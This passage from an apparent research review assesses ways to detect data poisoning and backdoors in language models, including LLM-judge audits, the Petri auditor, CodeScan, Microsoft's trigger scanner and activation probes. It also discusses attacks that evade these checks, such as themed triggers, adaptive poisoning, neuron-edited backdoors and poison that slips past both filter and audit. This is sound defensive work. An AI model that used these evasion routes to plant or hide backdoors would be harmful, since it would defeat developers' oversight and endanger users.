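In the simplest audit, each model answered four questions, such as what its favourite thing was and where its loyalty lay. Another language model, GPT-5, read the answers and decided whether something was wrong. In a second audit, called prefilling, each model was given the first few words of its answer and finished the sentence. Prefilling wasn't available for the two closed models. The table shows how often GPT-5 reported a problem.

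| Model audited | Standard attack, questions | Standard attack, prefilling | Backdoor, questions | Backdoor, prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | – | 20% | – |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | – | 10% | – |
| Gemma-3 | 100% | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| OLMo-2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Clean Gemma-3 | 30% | 40% | 10% | 40% |

Direct questioning flagged the standard attack every time, but it also flagged the clean model in 30% of evaluations. The 30% comes from repeated evaluations of one model, so a developer could reduce false alarms by running the audit five times and acting only if all five flagged the model. If the runs are independent, a clean model like this one would be flagged all five times about once in 400 attempts (0.3⁵). But Draganov and colleagues tested only one clean model, and others might have some harmless oddity that the judge flags every time.

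The judge was much worse at explaining what was wrong. It identified the standard attack as a planted preference in 0% to 60% of evaluations, depending on the model, and its explanations for GPT-4.1 Mini and OLMo-2 never mentioned Reagan. A developer would learn that the model was odd but might not know which data to remove.

On three of the four backdoored models, questioning did about as well as it did on the clean one, probably because the questions didn't contain the trigger that brings out the planted preference. The exception is Gemma-3, with a rate of 80% against 10% for its clean counterpart. This is also the only fair comparison in the table, since the other three students have no clean version. But even for Gemma-3, direct questioning never led the judge to identify a backdoor or mention Reagan or Catholicism. The rates are all multiples of 10% and probably come from few evaluations,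 so I would not read much into any single one.

The study also used Petri, an automated auditor in which one language model questions the model being tested over many turns and another rates the conversation from 0 to 10 for how much the tested model needs attention. The models with the standard attack scored between 6.2 and 7.8, and the clean one scored 6.4. Telling the auditor to look for favouritism didn't help much: the attacked models then scored between 4.0 and 6.4, and the clean one scored 4.5. Four blunt questions therefore worked better than a long conversation, perhaps because one of them asked almost directly about the planted preference. A developer who doesn't know what behaviour to expect can't rely on asking such a question.

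### Scanning a code model for planted flaws

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, a scanner for code models that does not need to know the trigger. It relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to complete the planted code once its first token is in place, even without the trigger.

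To use CodeScan, the defender picks a type of security flaw and collects 20 harmless, unfinished programs in which it could occur. For each token in a large vocabulary, CodeScan adds the token to the end of all 20 programs and lets the model being tested continue them. It then compares the structure of the continuations, ignoring details such as variable names. If many of them share a structure, a language model (GPT-5 mini) checks whether the shared code contains the flaw. This check is needed because some harmless code, such as a list of months, also looks much the same in every program.

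The main test covered three types of flaw and 111 models with about 7 billion parameters each. CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models and recovered the planted flaw in 81 of them. It also wrongly flagged two of the 27 clean models, while an earlier scanner, which compares exact tokens instead of structure, wrongly flagged 19. A scan with CodeScan took just under an hour on average.

Yan and colleagues then considered an attacker who knows about CodeScan and tries to plant enough poison for the attack to work but too little for the scan to detect. They tested one model and one flaw, poisoning between about 0.2% and 5% of the data, and found no amount that achieved this. CodeScan could recover the flaw even when the attack rarely worked. However, the researchers gave the scanner the correct first token, so the tests show that the flaw was detectable with that help, but not that a full scan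 would have found it in time.

The other attacker planted three differently structured versions of the same flaw in one model. CodeScan found two and missed the third. The missed version was a weak attack, appearing among the model's top five suggestions for only two of 20 programs. Since the scan found the other two, a developer would have rejected the model anyway. The miss matters more if the developer wants to repair the model, or if an attacker finds a way to plant only the version that the scan misses.

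CodeScan's main limitation is that the defender has to name the flaws in advance. A model can pass the scan for every listed flaw and still contain an unlisted one. CodeScan also can't detect planted behaviour that isn't a security flaw, such as recommending one company's libraries.

### Searching the weights for a trigger

Microsoft has developed a scanner that requires the model's weights but no list of flaws or knowledge of the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that backdoored models memorise their poisoned training data unusually well. When given only the marker that opens a user's turn, a backdoored model often produced whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.

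The scanner collects 510 such outputs, using different sampling settings, and extracts the pieces of text that recur. It then puts each piece in front of ordinary prompts and measures three signs of a real trigger: the model processes the piece almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less varied, and that output differs sharply from what it would otherwise write. An approximate match to the trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

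Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner worked on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, with few false alarms. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it rebuilt a working trigger in most but not all of six models with a backdoor that makes them write insecure code, which can take many forms.

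Triggers that consist of a theme or situation rather than fixed wording seem to be harder still. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 outputs from a model with such a backdoor, and only one was related to it. The test used a single sampling setting and not the full scanner, so it is stronger evidence against the scanner's premise than against the scanner itself. Qin, Hua and colleagues had an easier task because they already knew what the backdoor made the model do and only had to find out when. Their methods recovered themed triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

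Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the model learned the backdoor through fine-tuning. A backdoor made by editing neurons involves no poisoned examples, so the model presumably has none to leak. Poisoned examples from pretraining might be harder to extract, because the model has since learned from a lot of other text.

Another approach is to detect the backdoor when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. They detected almost perfectly when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave. The paper warns that an attacker who knows the probe might train a backdoor to avoid it. For agents, a developer can also screen each action before it runs.

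### Whether the checks fail together

Suppose a filter misses 10% of attacks and an audit also misses 10%. It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that only 1% get past both. The correct calculation is

P(both miss) = P(filter misses) × P(audit misses, given that the filter missed)

If attacks that evade the filter also tend to evade the audit, the audit could miss nearly all of them and add almost no protection. To measure how many it misses, researchers have to test the audit on models trained on poison that has already passed the filter.

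Draganov and colleagues came close to doing this, because before training the models they removed everything a similar filter could detect. Against the standard attack, the informed judge caught few of the poisoned examples, but the audit's direct questioning raised an alarm every time. Against the backdoor, the filter and the audit both failed on most of the models. The filter failed because the poisoned examples were harmlessly worded, and the audit failed because its questions lacked the trigger. One attacker could arrange both, so checks with different weaknesses won't necessarily fail independently.

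The evidence from CodeScan is more encouraging. Of the 84 poisoned models in its evaluation, 36 contained flaws from CodeBreaker, the attack that disguises insecure code from scanners and GPT-4. CodeScan flagged all 36, so it can catch poisoning that a filter based on static analysis may miss.

A scan like CodeScan may add less to a filter that uses a current language model. On 300 samples of disguised insecure code, GPT-5 mini found the flaw in 95%, while GPT-4 found it in 36% of the samples disguised from scanners and 12% of those disguised from GPT-4. A developer could therefore use GPT-5 mini on the training data directly, though the samples contained no secure code, so these figures don't show how many false alarms it would raise. If the filter and the scan both relied on GPT-5 mini, they would miss the same flaws. In the one test of this problem, Yan and colleagues used GPT-5 to disguise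 a flaw from GPT-5, and CodeScan still found it. The test addresses the problem directly, but it is weak evidence because it covered only one model.

For the other combinations, independence is an assumption. Draganov and colleagues conclude that robust protection requires provenance, checks on whole datasets and audits of the finished model, but they didn't test the three together. Microsoft advises using its scanner as one part of a broader defence, but didn't measure how much it adds to the other parts. The scanner searches for memorised text that recurs, and filters such as KillBadCode also depend on repetition, so poison without a repeated phrase might get past both.

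Provenance checks, which verify where data came from, are probably the most independent of content filtering, because an attacker's ability to steal a supplier's password doesn't depend on how convincing the poisoned documents are. But the two checks can fail together if developers filter data from trusted suppliers less strictly. An attacker who breaks into one of those suppliers then gets past both.
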